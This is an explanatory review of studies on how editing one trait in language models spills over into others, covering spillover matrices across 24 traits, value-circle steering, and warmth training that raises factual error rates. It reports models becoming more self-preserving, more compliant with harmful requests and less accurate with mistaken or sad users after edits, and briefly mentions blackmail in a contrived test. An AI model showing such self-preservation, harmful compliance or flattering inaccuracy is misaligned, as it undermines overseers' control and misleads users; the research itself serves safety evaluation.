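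Here σ is the standard deviation of the logits of individual answers on trait B, across the original model and all versions edited by the same method. If σ is 2, a change of 1.37 becomes a spillover score of 0.68. Dividing by σ puts all the traits on one scale but hides how big a change is in the judge's points. A trait that hardly varies can have a high spillover score after a small change.

One drawback of stretching the ends of the scale is that a move from 95 to 100 adds 2.45 to the logit, more than a move from 50 to 80. For a trait that starts near the top or bottom, the result can therefore depend on whether the judge tends to give a near-perfect answer 95 or 100.

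Each combination of model and method gives a 24-by-24 table of scores, called a spillover matrix. Each row is for the trait an edit targeted, and each column is for a trait the judge scored. The 24 cells on the diagonal show how well each edit worked, and the other 552 show spillover.

### The size of typical spillover

Traits other than the target moved, on average, about a quarter as far as the target did (median ratio 0.27). The ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and model, and for both raising and lowering traits. Edits that moved their target further also tended to have more spillover (correlation 0.45).

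The ratio of 0.27 can't be compared directly with the steering results of Bhandari and colleagues, where another trait often moved as far as the target. Their table gives the largest change among four other traits, while the ratio is an average over 23. If an edit raises its target by 2.0 and moves the others by 0.54 on average, one of them could still move by 2.0 while the rest move by about 0.47. Some single effects were large. Fine-tuning for certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2, averaged over the models.

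Random error also adds to the average, because the average ignores whether a change is up or down, so errors can't cancel. The team ran each edit only once, so it couldn't measure how much the results vary from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models and found that the models' own randomness accounted for 73 to 96% of the uncertainty in a measured change, and inconsistency in the scorer for only 2 to 16%. If the same holds here, repeating the edits would reduce the error more than rescoring the answers. Rescoring with the same judge also can't reveal a consistent bias in that judge. Hunter and colleagues tried a second judge, which agreed with the first very well overall, but the correlation was 0.69 on the trait where the two judges agreed least.

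The spillover matrices from fine-tuning correlate at 0.69 on average between models. Accidents of a single training run would not recur in a different model, so this agreement supports the general pattern. A single cell in one model's matrix is much less certain.

### Drift and training on nothing in particular

Hunter and colleagues estimated drift by averaging each column of the matrix, leaving out the edit that targeted that column's trait. On average, Qwen3.5-9B claimed sentience more (+0.72), complied with more harmful requests (+0.56) and showed less care for the user (−0.99) after fine-tuning.

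The team also fine-tuned three copies of each model on answers written to show no particular trait. On Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training moved the same three traits in the same directions, but only by +0.15, +0.15 and −0.34. It shifted that model's traits about half as much as typical spillover did. Across all traits and models, the shifts from neutral training correlate with the drift estimate at 0.46.

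The two estimates may differ because answers with a strong character disturb a model more than bland ones do, whatever the character is. Or the drift estimate may include some real spillover, because the 24 traits are not a balanced sample and nearly all the edits raised a trait instead of lowering it. If narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence each make a model more likely to claim sentience, the average over all edits will be positive even if no change is common to every edit. Neutral training doesn't have this problem, so it is the safer baseline, though it may be too low.

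Much of the drift in Qwen3.5-9B is toward its own base version, with fine-tuning tending to move the assistant's trait scores closer to the base model's. The correlation between the initial difference in scores and the change from fine-tuning is 0.88. Part of that could come from a general pull toward the middle of the scale, but the correlation is still 0.72 after controlling for each trait's starting score. For the neutral training, it is 0.43. Plausibly, almost any further training weakens some of the character that the company trained into the assistant.

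Earlier work found something similar in a narrower setting. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that a model trained against its assistant training, for example on unsafe answers after safe ones, quickly returns to the behaviour it learned from its original text. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to the original text having more influence, because there is far more of it than of the examples used to shape the assistant. The finding about Qwen is broader, because training for cooperation or virtue ethics does not obviously oppose assistant training.

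Drift also appeared in the model's activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, with 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, the team measured how each edit shifted the model's average activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine similarity, between 0.09 and 0.84, even for traits that behave as opposites. A single axis shared by all the edits accounted for about half the length of each shift. After the team removed that axis, the shifts for opposite traits were still no more opposed than those for random pairs.

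Some of the change under neutral training is less orderly. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were trained on data with no intended preference, some of their preferences for animals still strengthened and others weakened. The stronger a preference was at the start, the more it tended to fluctuate, with a correlation of 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another. A researcher who wants to subtract drift therefore needs several neutral runs on the same model, because the correction may vary between runs.

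### Forecasting the spillover of fine-tuning

Hunter and colleagues tested many ways to forecast how fine-tuning for one trait would affect another. For each one, they calculated the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured spillover across every pair of different traits in every model.

| Forecast of the effect on B of fine-tuning for A | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The effect of fine-tuning for A in the other models | 0.71 |
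| The effect of a system prompt for A in the same model | 0.58 |
| Drift: the average effect on B of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| The effect of reinforcement learning for A in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| The effect on B of training on nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 |
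| Symmetry: the effect on A of fine-tuning for B | 0.18 |

The drift forecast doesn't use any information about the target. To predict how training for cooperation affects certainty, it averages how training for every trait except those two affected certainty. It does as well as a system prompt for cooperation, which is a reason for caution about the whole table. A forecast can reach 0.58 by predicting the average change in each scored trait, without any information about how two particular traits are linked.

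For a developer, the system prompt is still the more useful method because it needs no training. Before fine-tuning an assistant to be more cooperative, the developer can prompt it to be cooperative, score it on other traits and look for worrying changes. Examples in the prompt were less reliable, predicting the spillover of fine-tuning well in the base model (0.67) but badly in the assistant version of the same model (0.16). The reason isn't clear, though this method failed to raise six of the 24 traits in the assistant.

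The best forecast came from other models, but its score should be read cautiously. Two of the three models are versions of each other, and all three shared the same training answers, test questions and judge. If the 50 answers written to show cooperation also happen to be blunt, all three models will learn to be blunt. Their agreement shows that the spillover is repeatable, but the data may be the cause. Models agreed even more closely with system prompts, at 0.83, but they all received the same wording there too.

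Claude Opus 5.5 could read the definitions, questions and scoring guides for all 24 traits, but not the results. The team asked it for forecasts under several theories of how training generalises. One theory was that a model learns surface style, such as warmth or length, and another was that spillover depends on the angle between trait directions. No theory clearly produced better forecasts than letting Claude choose its own approach. Repeated runs with the same instructions ranged from 0.29 to 0.35, so small differences between theories are weak evidence that one is better.

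The edited models were even worse at predicting how their own traits would change. Each model predicted whether training for one trait would raise, lower or not change another, sometimes after seeing five of the training examples. The models got the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's best forecasts.

Before releasing the results, the team also invited outsiders to submit a forecast, or a theory that Claude could turn into one. A team member, megasilverfist (2026), reports how they did in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*. The best outside entry, named Quine, scored 0.36 out of a possible 0.85. But it had 672 blank cells, and counting those as forecasts of no change lowers its score to 0.28, below several of the team's own forecasts.

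### How far human correlations go

For the forecast from human traits, Claude matched each of the 24 traits to its nearest human counterpart. It then used published correlations to rate each trait on six broad dimensions, such as empathy and rule-following. The forecast for each pair of traits was proportional to the cosine similarity between their ratings. These forecasts scored 0.32 overall, well above chance, and 0.41 on the pairs that correlate most strongly in people.

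The forecast's accuracy depended heavily on which trait received the spillover. Its correlation with the measured changes was 0.49 to 0.71 for narcissism, power-seeking, claims of superintelligence and compliance with harmful requests, but −0.14 for self-preservation, probably because there is little research on how people respond to being switched off. The forecast also predicted that certainty would have almost no effect on agreeableness, but that effect was one of the largest in the experiment.

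Claude chose the ratings by hand, so some errors may come from its choices rather than from human psychology. But telling Claude to rely on human psychology gave no better forecasts than telling it nothing. Tables of human correlations are a reasonable source of first guesses, but a developer who tested only the traits those tables suggest would miss some of the biggest changes.

### Harmless targets that raised worrying traits

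Several harmless-sounding edits raised traits that a developer would want to keep low. The table lists the strongest effects of fine-tuning, averaged over the three models.

| Trait the edit raised on purpose | Worrying trait that rose with it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Complying with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Taste for risk | Complying with harmful requests | +0.65 |
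| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Duty-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

For example, if σ is 2 and an answer to a harmful request scored 20 for compliance before the edit, a rise of 0.84 would take the score to about 58.

In human writing, characters with feelings usually want to go on living, so a model may have learned to associate claiming sentience with wanting to survive. The first doesn't imply the second, since a model could say that it has feelings and also accept being shut down. *Consciousness Cluster* studies the same kind of edit by training models to say that they are conscious and then asking for their views on shutdown and monitoring, topics that were absent from the training.

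The cooperation result is stranger, because cooperative people tend to be agreeable, yet this edit lowered both agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52. Perhaps the model learned to go along with whoever is asking, even when the request would hurt someone. The experiment didn't test that explanation, and drift accounts for some of the increase in compliance. In Qwen3.5-9B, edits for other traits raised compliance by 0.56 on average, and neutral training raised it by 0.15. Subtracting one or the other from the cooperation edit's increase of 0.84 leaves 0.28 or 0.69 that might be due to cooperation in particular. This is a rough estimate, because 0.84 is an average over three models and the baselines are for one.

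The figures in the table are also likely to be somewhat too high. They are the largest among about a hundred pairs of a harmless target and a worrying trait, and the largest results tend to be inflated by chance. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the effects were positive in all three models. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, however innocent its purpose, and the evidence is strong enough to support that recommendation.

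### Why the effect of A on B may differ from the effect of B on A

If spillover were symmetric, a researcher could use one experiment instead of many to find which traits are risky to train. They could train a model to be power-seeking, see which harmless traits also rose, and expect training for those traits to make a model more power-seeking.

Spillover from fine-tuning is mostly not symmetric between traits. The effect of training trait B on trait A predicts the effect of training A on B at only 0.18. For example, fine-tuning for spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43, but fine-tuning for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08.

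This is partly because a spiteful answer is nearly always punitive too, but an ambitious answer need not be spiteful. To allow for floor and ceiling effects, the analysis also excluded cells where a trait started near an end of the scale and the effect on it was close to zero.

Drift can also make symmetric links look asymmetric. Suppose that training for either care for the user or claims of sentience raises the other by 0.2, and that any fine-tuning also raises sentience claims by 0.7 and lowers care by 1.0. Training for care then raises sentience claims by 0.9, while training for sentience claims lowers care by 0.8, even though the link is the same in both directions.

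For reinforcement learning, the symmetry forecast reached 0.56. This may be because the method trains on the model's own answers, so it brings in fewer of another writer's habits. The symmetry could also be an artifact of the judge, which both supplied the reward and scored the spillover. If the judge tends to reward the same features of an answer under two different scoring guides, training for either trait will raise the score on the other. Using a different judge for the final scores would help to tell the two explanations apart. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which might offer another approach.

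### Three groups of traits that move together

Hunter and colleagues then looked for groups of traits that rise and fall together across edits. They left out five traits that concern taste, reasoning style or safety, and ran a factor analysis on the other 19. Each model's 73 to 89 edited versions took the place of human respondents. Before the analysis, the team subtracted each method's average change from the results to remove the drift common to all edits made by that method.

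Three factors explain about half of the variation. Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, taste for risk and power-seeking all load above 0.8 on the largest factor, and sycophancy loads at 0.73. The second factor has agreeableness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness at the other, with weaker contributions from spitefulness and neuroticism. The third combines honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78) and duty-based ethics (0.75).

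Sycophancy moved with grandiosity, though one might expect flattery to go with kindness. Similarly, cooperation was not in the same group as agreeableness, which fits the finding that training for cooperation made models less agreeable.

The factors were nearly the same in all three models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 between each model's loadings and the combined loadings of the other two. The number of factors is less certain. A standard check supported three factors for the two Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but just one or two when the team used only the fine-tuning runs that raised a trait. Like the cross-model forecasts, the match between models depends on using the same questions and judge for every model.

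These factors come from edited models, unlike those Contreras found, so they bear directly on spillover. But they would not have helped anyone predict the rise in self-preservation, the worrying trait that harmless edits raised most often, because its strongest loading on any factor was −0.07. The authors see the human-like groups as partial support for the persona selection model, a theory in which training selects among characters that a model has learned from text, but they say it doesn't explain why the editing method changes the spillover so much.

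### What the training answers carry besides the target trait

The 50 training answers express more than the target trait, as do the texts that researchers use to compute trait directions. The filtering reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the spillover comes from the training answers and how much from the model.

An earlier version of the experiment gave direct evidence that the dispositions of the model writing the training data come through. Three models answered prompts with no instructions about character, and the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the answers. On each trait, the trained copy's score usually moved from Llama's in the direction of the writer's. The correlation between the writer's difference from Llama and the copy's change was 0.90 when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini.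 For Nemotron it was 0.38, no better than chance.

Removing suspicious examples may not remove the unwanted behaviours a model learns from fine-tuning. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied several that Gemini picked up this way, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Having a different model write the answers to small sets of prompts removed these behaviours, but deleting those prompts did not, so something in the remaining answers evidently still produced them.

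In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the training answers. Imitating Claude could explain some of the drift, but it doesn't easily explain why Qwen became more willing to help with harmful requests, since Claude normally refuses them. The pull toward the base model explains that change better.

System prompts and reinforcement learning change a model without showing it any of the 50 answers. If the answers alone caused the spillover, neither method should predict the effects of fine-tuning, yet system prompts did so at 0.58 and reinforcement learning at 0.42. The comparison with reinforcement learning is cleaner, because the system prompts come from the same descriptions of high and low traits that the team used to produce the answers. But the judge's habits are still common to reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. To separate the writer's influence from the trait's,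 researchers could have several models write answers for the same trait and compare the spillover from each set. The test on Llama did this only for answers that targeted no trait.

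## Steering toward one human value: effects on compatible and opposing values

Hunter and colleagues based their forecast from human psychology on ratings that Claude chose by hand, because no single psychological theory covers the 24 traits they edited. Values do have such a theory, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992. It holds that people across cultures recognise the same basic values, and that these values form a circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation. Values on opposite sides conflict, because an action that serves one tends to work against the other.

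In the circle of values, benevolence (care for the people close to you) is next to universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Self-direction (independent thought and action) is opposite conformity (keeping to rules and not upsetting others). The values between self-direction and conformity are stimulation (excitement and novelty), hedonism (pleasure), achievement, power, security and tradition on one side of the circle, and universalism and benevolence on the other. If a model's values formed the same circle, an edit toward one value would raise its neighbours, lower its opposites, and have little effect on values a quarter of the way round.

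### What happens when people's values change

Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) tested this prediction on people in *Changing, priming, and acting on values*. When they raised the importance participants gave to one set of values, participants also gave more importance to compatible values and less to incompatible ones.

Behaviour followed the same pattern in their later experiments, which used priming, a way of bringing a value to mind without arguing for it. In one experiment, 112 psychology students memorised word pairs, according to a summary by the Common Cause Foundation, a non-profit that works on social values. Students whose words included "ambitious" and "successful" then found more words in a puzzle than a control group and were less helpful to the experimenter. Students who memorised benevolence words found fewer words and helped more. Psychologists have struggled to reproduce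 many priming results from that period, so the behavioural findings deserve less weight than the changes in values.

### Twenty values and 190 predictions

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, asked whether steering a language model produces the same pattern. They used a version of the circle with 20 values, which splits some of Schwartz's values into narrower ones. The values sit at equal intervals, so neighbours are 18° apart, and the predicted similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them:

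predicted similarity = cos(18° × number of steps apart, going the shorter way round)

| Pair | Steps apart | Angle | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (caring) and universalism (concern) | 1 | 18° | 0.95 |
| Achievement and power (resources) | 2 | 36° | 0.81 |
| Achievement and security (societal) | 5 | 90° | 0 |
| Self-direction (action) and conformity (rules) | 10 | 180° | −1 |

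To find a direction for each value, the team built about 26,000 items, each with a question, an answer that expresses the value and an answer that doesn't. Most came from a collection of arguments that people had already labelled with values. The argument served as the answer expressing the value, and a language model wrote the other, so every direction probably contains some general difference between human and machine writing. The team removed what the 20 directions had in common by subtracting their average from each. It then calculated the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs and correlated the results with the predictions.

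That test concerns only the vectors. To measure spillover, the team steered a model toward value A and checked how often it chose the answer expressing value B in two-option questions. Some edits raise the scores of nearly all values, and some values rise under nearly any edit, so the team subtracted the mean of each row and column from the table of changes. Suppose steering toward achievement raises power by 9 points, benevolence by 3, and the other values by 6 on average. Subtracting the row mean of 6 leaves +3 for power and −3 for benevolence. These are the final scores if the column means are equal.

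The overall transfer score multiplies each of these numbers by the predicted similarity and averages the products. A rise in a neighbour and a fall in an opposite both increase the score. *Steering Geometry* reports that an edit suppresses opposing values when they rise less, or fall more, than other values under the same edit. In the example, benevolence counts as suppressed even though it rose by 3 points.

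### Similar gains on the target, different spillover

The team compared seven steering methods. Four are activation-based, so they start from the difference in activations between the two kinds of answer. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses the difference of means, as Panickssery and colleagues did. SAS takes a similar difference after converting the activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. SphericalSteer rotates the activation toward the CAA direction, and ODESteer moves it in small steps toward the region where a classifier detects the value.

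The other three methods, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, are output-optimised. They search for a change in the activations that makes the value-expressing answer more likely, whether or not the model normally represents the value that way.

The table gives the rank correlation between measured and predicted similarity, and the gain on the target value in percentage points. "Qwen" is the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, "Qwen, tuned" is the instruction-tuned version, and "Llama" is Llama 3.1 8B.

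| Method | Qwen | Qwen, tuned | Llama | Target gain, Qwen | Target gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (raw activations) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | | |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
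| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

On Qwen, OPT raised the target value about as much as SAS did, but its directions bore almost no relation to the circle. Spillover also differed between the two types of method. With the activation-based methods, the effect on other values declined with distance from the target, and the rank correlation between closeness and average effect was 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. With the output-optimised methods, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and negative on Llama.

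Stronger steering could explain part of this on Llama, where three of the activation-based methods raised the target more than twice as much as any output-optimised method. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the overall transfer score correlated at 0.84 with how well the directions matched the circle and at 0.78 with the target gain, but the difference between these correlations means little with so few cases. ODESteer is a better comparison because its gain on Llama was close to those of the output-optimised methods, and its spillover still followed the circle.

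Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that output-optimised methods shift related values less predictably, but their transfer score doesn't measure how large those shifts are. A method scores near zero if it shifts other values a lot but at random, or if it changes the target value as intended and leaves the others alone, which is what many developers want.

### How much of the circle comes from the labels

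The correlation of 0.51 is far from perfect, but Schwartz's circle also fits human questionnaires only approximately. The reported probability of getting such a result by chance, less than 1 in 10 trillion, is too low because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent, although they all come from the same 20 directions.

The labels could also produce part of the circle. A single argument can express several values, so about 9,300 arguments produced about 25,500 items. An argument for higher salaries labeled both "achievement" and "power" can contribute to both directions and make them similar, regardless of what the model has learned. The team tested this by preferring arguments with only one label, which made up about half of the new sample. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. It also fell for raw activations, from 0.22 to 0.12,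 so CAA kept most of its advantage over the unsteered model. On Llama, the correlation for CAA fell only from 0.50 to 0.43.

Shared labels can't explain the split between methods, because the output-optimised methods learned from the same items and didn't recover the circle. The split also remained when the team paraphrased all the questions and answers. The individual transfer figures are noisier than the averages because the team tested each value on only 20 of its 200 sampled items, so one changed answer moves a score by 5 points.

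### Model size and instruction tuning

The match with the circle improved with model size. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.34, 0.41 and 0.46 for the models with 2, 4 and 9 billion. For Gemma 3, it rose from 0.13 at 1 billion parameters to 0.41 at 12 billion. The match improved much less with raw activations.

Comparisons between model families are less reliable. *Steering Geometry* reports a correlation of 0.50 for CAA on Llama 3.1 8B in one table and 0.37 in another, and many of the differences between families are smaller than this 0.13 gap. A more capable model also doesn't necessarily match better, since Gemma 4 31B reached 0.38, below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

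Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, weakened the match for all seven methods, from 0.46 to 0.24 for CAA. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that this training erodes a value structure the model learned from text. The training might instead make the assistant express some values in nearly all its answers, leaving less contrast for the methods to detect. The spillover tests used base models, but nearly all deployed systems are instruction-tuned, so their spillover may follow the circle less closely.

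### The same split for moral foundations

Since Schwartz's theory could be a special case, the team repeated the vector test with moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into six kinds. Care and equality form a family because they concern protecting individuals, while proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity concern binding groups together. The team tested whether directions within a family were more similar than directions from different families, since the theory doesn't place the foundations on a circle.

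The 1,200 items came from Reddit posts that at least three trained annotators had given the same single label, which avoids the problem of shared labels. For activation-based methods, the average cosine was 0.04 to 0.10 higher for pairs within a family than for pairs from different families. The difference was about 0.001 for raw activations and ranged from −0.03 to 0.03 for the output-optimised methods. This supports the split into families, but the differences are small and there are only 15 pairs. The team also didn't steer toward one foundation and score the others.

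### Steering values with a prompt

Prompts can produce the circular pattern in a deployed assistant, though a 2024 study made this look doubtful. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found that adding only the name of a Schwartz value to a prompt changed answers to questions about that value less than adding the name of an unrelated value did.

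In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) had more success with GPT-4o by adding a definition of the value. They measured the effect with 520 responses to real users' questions. People had rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts and filled in a values questionnaire, so the team knew which values were held by the people each response appealed to. GPT-4o then rated the same responses from 1 to 6. The table gives the change in each score after the model was told it held one value.

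| Value in the prompt | Its own change | Highest change elsewhere | Lowest change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.66 | security +0.59 | power −0.41 |
| Benevolence | +0.11 | security +1.08 | stimulation −0.36 |
| Conformity | +0.38 | security +0.45 | hedonism −0.33 |
| Tradition | +0.70 | conformity +0.75 | benevolence −0.75 |
| Security | +0.56 | self-direction +0.84 | stimulation −0.67 |
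| Power | +0.55 | achievement +0.49 | universalism −1.10 |
| Achievement | +0.19 | self-direction +0.63 | universalism −0.67 |
| Hedonism | +0.77 | stimulation +0.24 | benevolence −0.89 |
| Stimulation | +0.33 | hedonism +0.67 | universalism −0.82 |
| Self-direction | +0.48 | security +0.39 | benevolence −0.32 |

Steering toward power raised achievement, its neighbour, almost as much as power itself, and lowered universalism, its opposite, by twice as much. The other results fit the circle of values less closely. With the ten values spaced evenly around the circle in the table's order, the target's immediate neighbours rose by 0.25 on average, and the value directly opposite fell by 0.18. There were large exceptions, such as steering toward security, which raised self-direction by 0.84 even though the two are supposed to conflict.

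Almost any profile in the prompt apparently lowers GPT-4o's benevolence score and raises its security score, which makes these effects a form of drift. Han and colleagues gave the model 25 demographic profiles, such as being male or aged 20 to 39. All 25 lowered benevolence, by 0.45 on average, and raised security, by 0.33 on average. They infer from the benevolence result that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of that value, but drift seems a simpler explanation. Measured against the average profile instead of an empty prompt, steering toward benevolence raised benevolence by 0.56 and security by 0.75. The same adjustment reduces the effect of steering toward power on universalism from −1.10 to −0.76 and hardly changes its effect on achievement.

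As with the personality prompts for GPT-3.5, a model told that it values power may just be playing the role of someone who loves power. The scores also come from the model rating itself.

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) prompted ten models to hold several values at once, then scored the written answers by having a judge model rank each one against texts of known intensity. Similar values added up roughly as requested, while opposed values traded off against each other. For example, when a model was told to reject both conformity and hedonism, often only one of them fell much. With five values in the prompt, the one marked as strongly held dominated the answer. Strong universalism could reduce conformity even when the model was instructed to show slightly more of it.

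These results suggest that a developer can't set values independently, even by asking for each one explicitly. They don't show how editing one value affects values the prompt doesn't mention. Activation steering had only a limited effect on the one model Kim and colleagues tried it on, so prompts may produce these trade-offs more readily than other kinds of edit.

### Causal graphs in place of a circle

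Arranging values in a circle, like measuring their cosine similarity, implies that steering toward either of two values should affect the other equally, but the effects on GPT-4o were often unequal. Steering toward power lowered universalism by 1.10, while steering toward universalism lowered power by 0.41. Steering toward benevolence raised security by 1.08, but steering toward security didn't change benevolence.

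In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) represented relations between values as arrows. An arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second, but not necessarily the reverse. They collected 2,525 sets of questionnaire answers on 17 values from each of two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, while varying the role the model played and amplifying single features of its activations.

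An algorithm then inferred the arrows. It first links every pair of values, then removes a link if the correlation disappears once other values are held constant. Suppose resilience and understanding rise together only because both depend on empathy. Among answers with the same empathy score, they don't correlate, so the algorithm removes the link. The arrows are still a statistical inference, since none of the edits changed one value alone.

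For comparison, GPT-4o drew a graph of how human values should influence each other, guided by Schwartz's theory. The models' own graphs gave better predictions for new roles and questions. When a value changed, the values downstream of it in the model's own graph changed 57 to 74% of the time, depending on the model and the type of edit, compared with 43 to 51% for values downstream in GPT-4o's graph.

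Kang and colleagues show that the structure of the models' values differs from GPT-4o's account of a theory. They conclude that it differs from the human structure, but GPT-4o's account isn't data from people. The forecasts were also rough, since values that should have stayed the same according to the model's graph still changed 46 to 56% of the time. The test counted any change, up or down, so it can't show whether compatible values rose and opposing ones fell.

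In the study, some edits changed many more values than others. Giving Gemma a role changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values, while amplifying one feature changed 4.3. For Llama, the averages were 7.7 and 4.2. The roles specified a name, gender, job and personality type and weren't aimed at any particular value, so a prompt written for one value might have narrower effects.

### Whether spillover that fits the theory is a fault

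Han and colleagues treat spillover to opposing values as a good sign. They argue that a model with a proper understanding of human values should become less universalist when it is steered toward power. If its responses placed more value on control over others but just as much on everyone's equal welfare, the model might have learned only to use the vocabulary of power. Abootorabi and colleagues add the practical argument that spillover in a known pattern is easier to anticipate.

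Kang and colleagues call such changes side effects and try to reduce them. A developer who wants a career coach to put more weight on achievement has no reason to want it to be less benevolent. In the human experiments, students primed with achievement were less helpful, and an assistant that copied them would be a worse assistant.

Conformity includes obeying rules and self-direction includes deciding one's own actions, so increasing one often has to reduce the other. People may also trade off achievement and benevolence, because time spent on ambition leaves less for friends, but a model answering one question at a time doesn't have this constraint. When acting as a career coach, it can recommend applying for a promotion and also suggest warning a colleague who wants the same job. If steering toward achievement removes the second suggestion, the developer still has to fix the problem, even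 if the theory predicted it.

Spillover that matches the theory is therefore better evidence about how a model represents values than about whether an edit is good. For the coach, the circle gives the developer a reason to check benevolence early. But the developer could not have predicted from the circle that steering GPT-4o toward security would raise self-direction, so the developer also has to check values that the circle gives no reason to check.

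## What trait edits cost in accuracy: warmth training and other cases

Hardly anyone wants an assistant that gets more facts wrong, though developers can disagree about whether it should become less benevolent. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether a friendly personality makes an assistant less accurate.

### Making the warm models

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its answers lead users to infer good intentions. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, balanced across factual, creative, technical and other requests, and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's answers. They told GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validating feelings and offering comfort, while keeping every fact and adding little length. The full instructions are in an earlier version of the study, *Training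 language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The team checked 50 rewritten answers against the originals.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the new answers. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, a small, older model, to calculate how much more likely a text was after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said" (and similar pairs). Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after the second pass. Human raters also found these models warmer than the originals.

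### More errors, especially for sad or mistaken users

The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The team asked each question on its own and with an added remark about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer. They asked every version with and without a wrong belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. GPT-4o marked about 440,000 answers as right or wrong, and the team compared a sample of its marks with human marks.

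The warm models' error rate on the plain questions rose by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The original models got 4 to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task, so the average relative increase was about 60%. The average increases in percentage points are below the study's headline figure of 10 to 30, so that figure must describe the worse combinations of model and question.

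| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A remark about the stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on two tests of general ability, the MMLU exam questions and a set of grade-school math problems. The only exception was Llama 8B's MMLU score, which fell by 8.6 points. A developer who relied on these tests would have found nothing wrong with four of the five models.

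### The cold-trained control

The extra errors might have come from fine-tuning itself rather than from warmth. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the results. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

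This is good evidence that training on these conversations doesn't lower accuracy by itself, but the cold control has two weaknesses. ChatGPT's original answers were probably fairly neutral, so the cold rewriting may have changed them less than the warm rewriting did. Cold training also made GPT-4o unstable, so the team used a lower learning rate for it than in warm training, though the other two models had the same settings in both. A stronger control would use a style equally far from the original but not warm, such as a comic or very formal one.

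Answer length explains little of the gap in error rates. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters and the original models' 877, and each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. The 143-character difference would therefore account for about 0.5 points of the 7.4-point gap.

Asking for warmth in a system prompt also tended to increase errors, though usually by less than warmth training did, and not on every model or task. Accuracy fell most when users stated wrong beliefs, by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B. Since prompting doesn't change the weights, this suggests that at least some of the lost accuracy comes from the warm manner itself.

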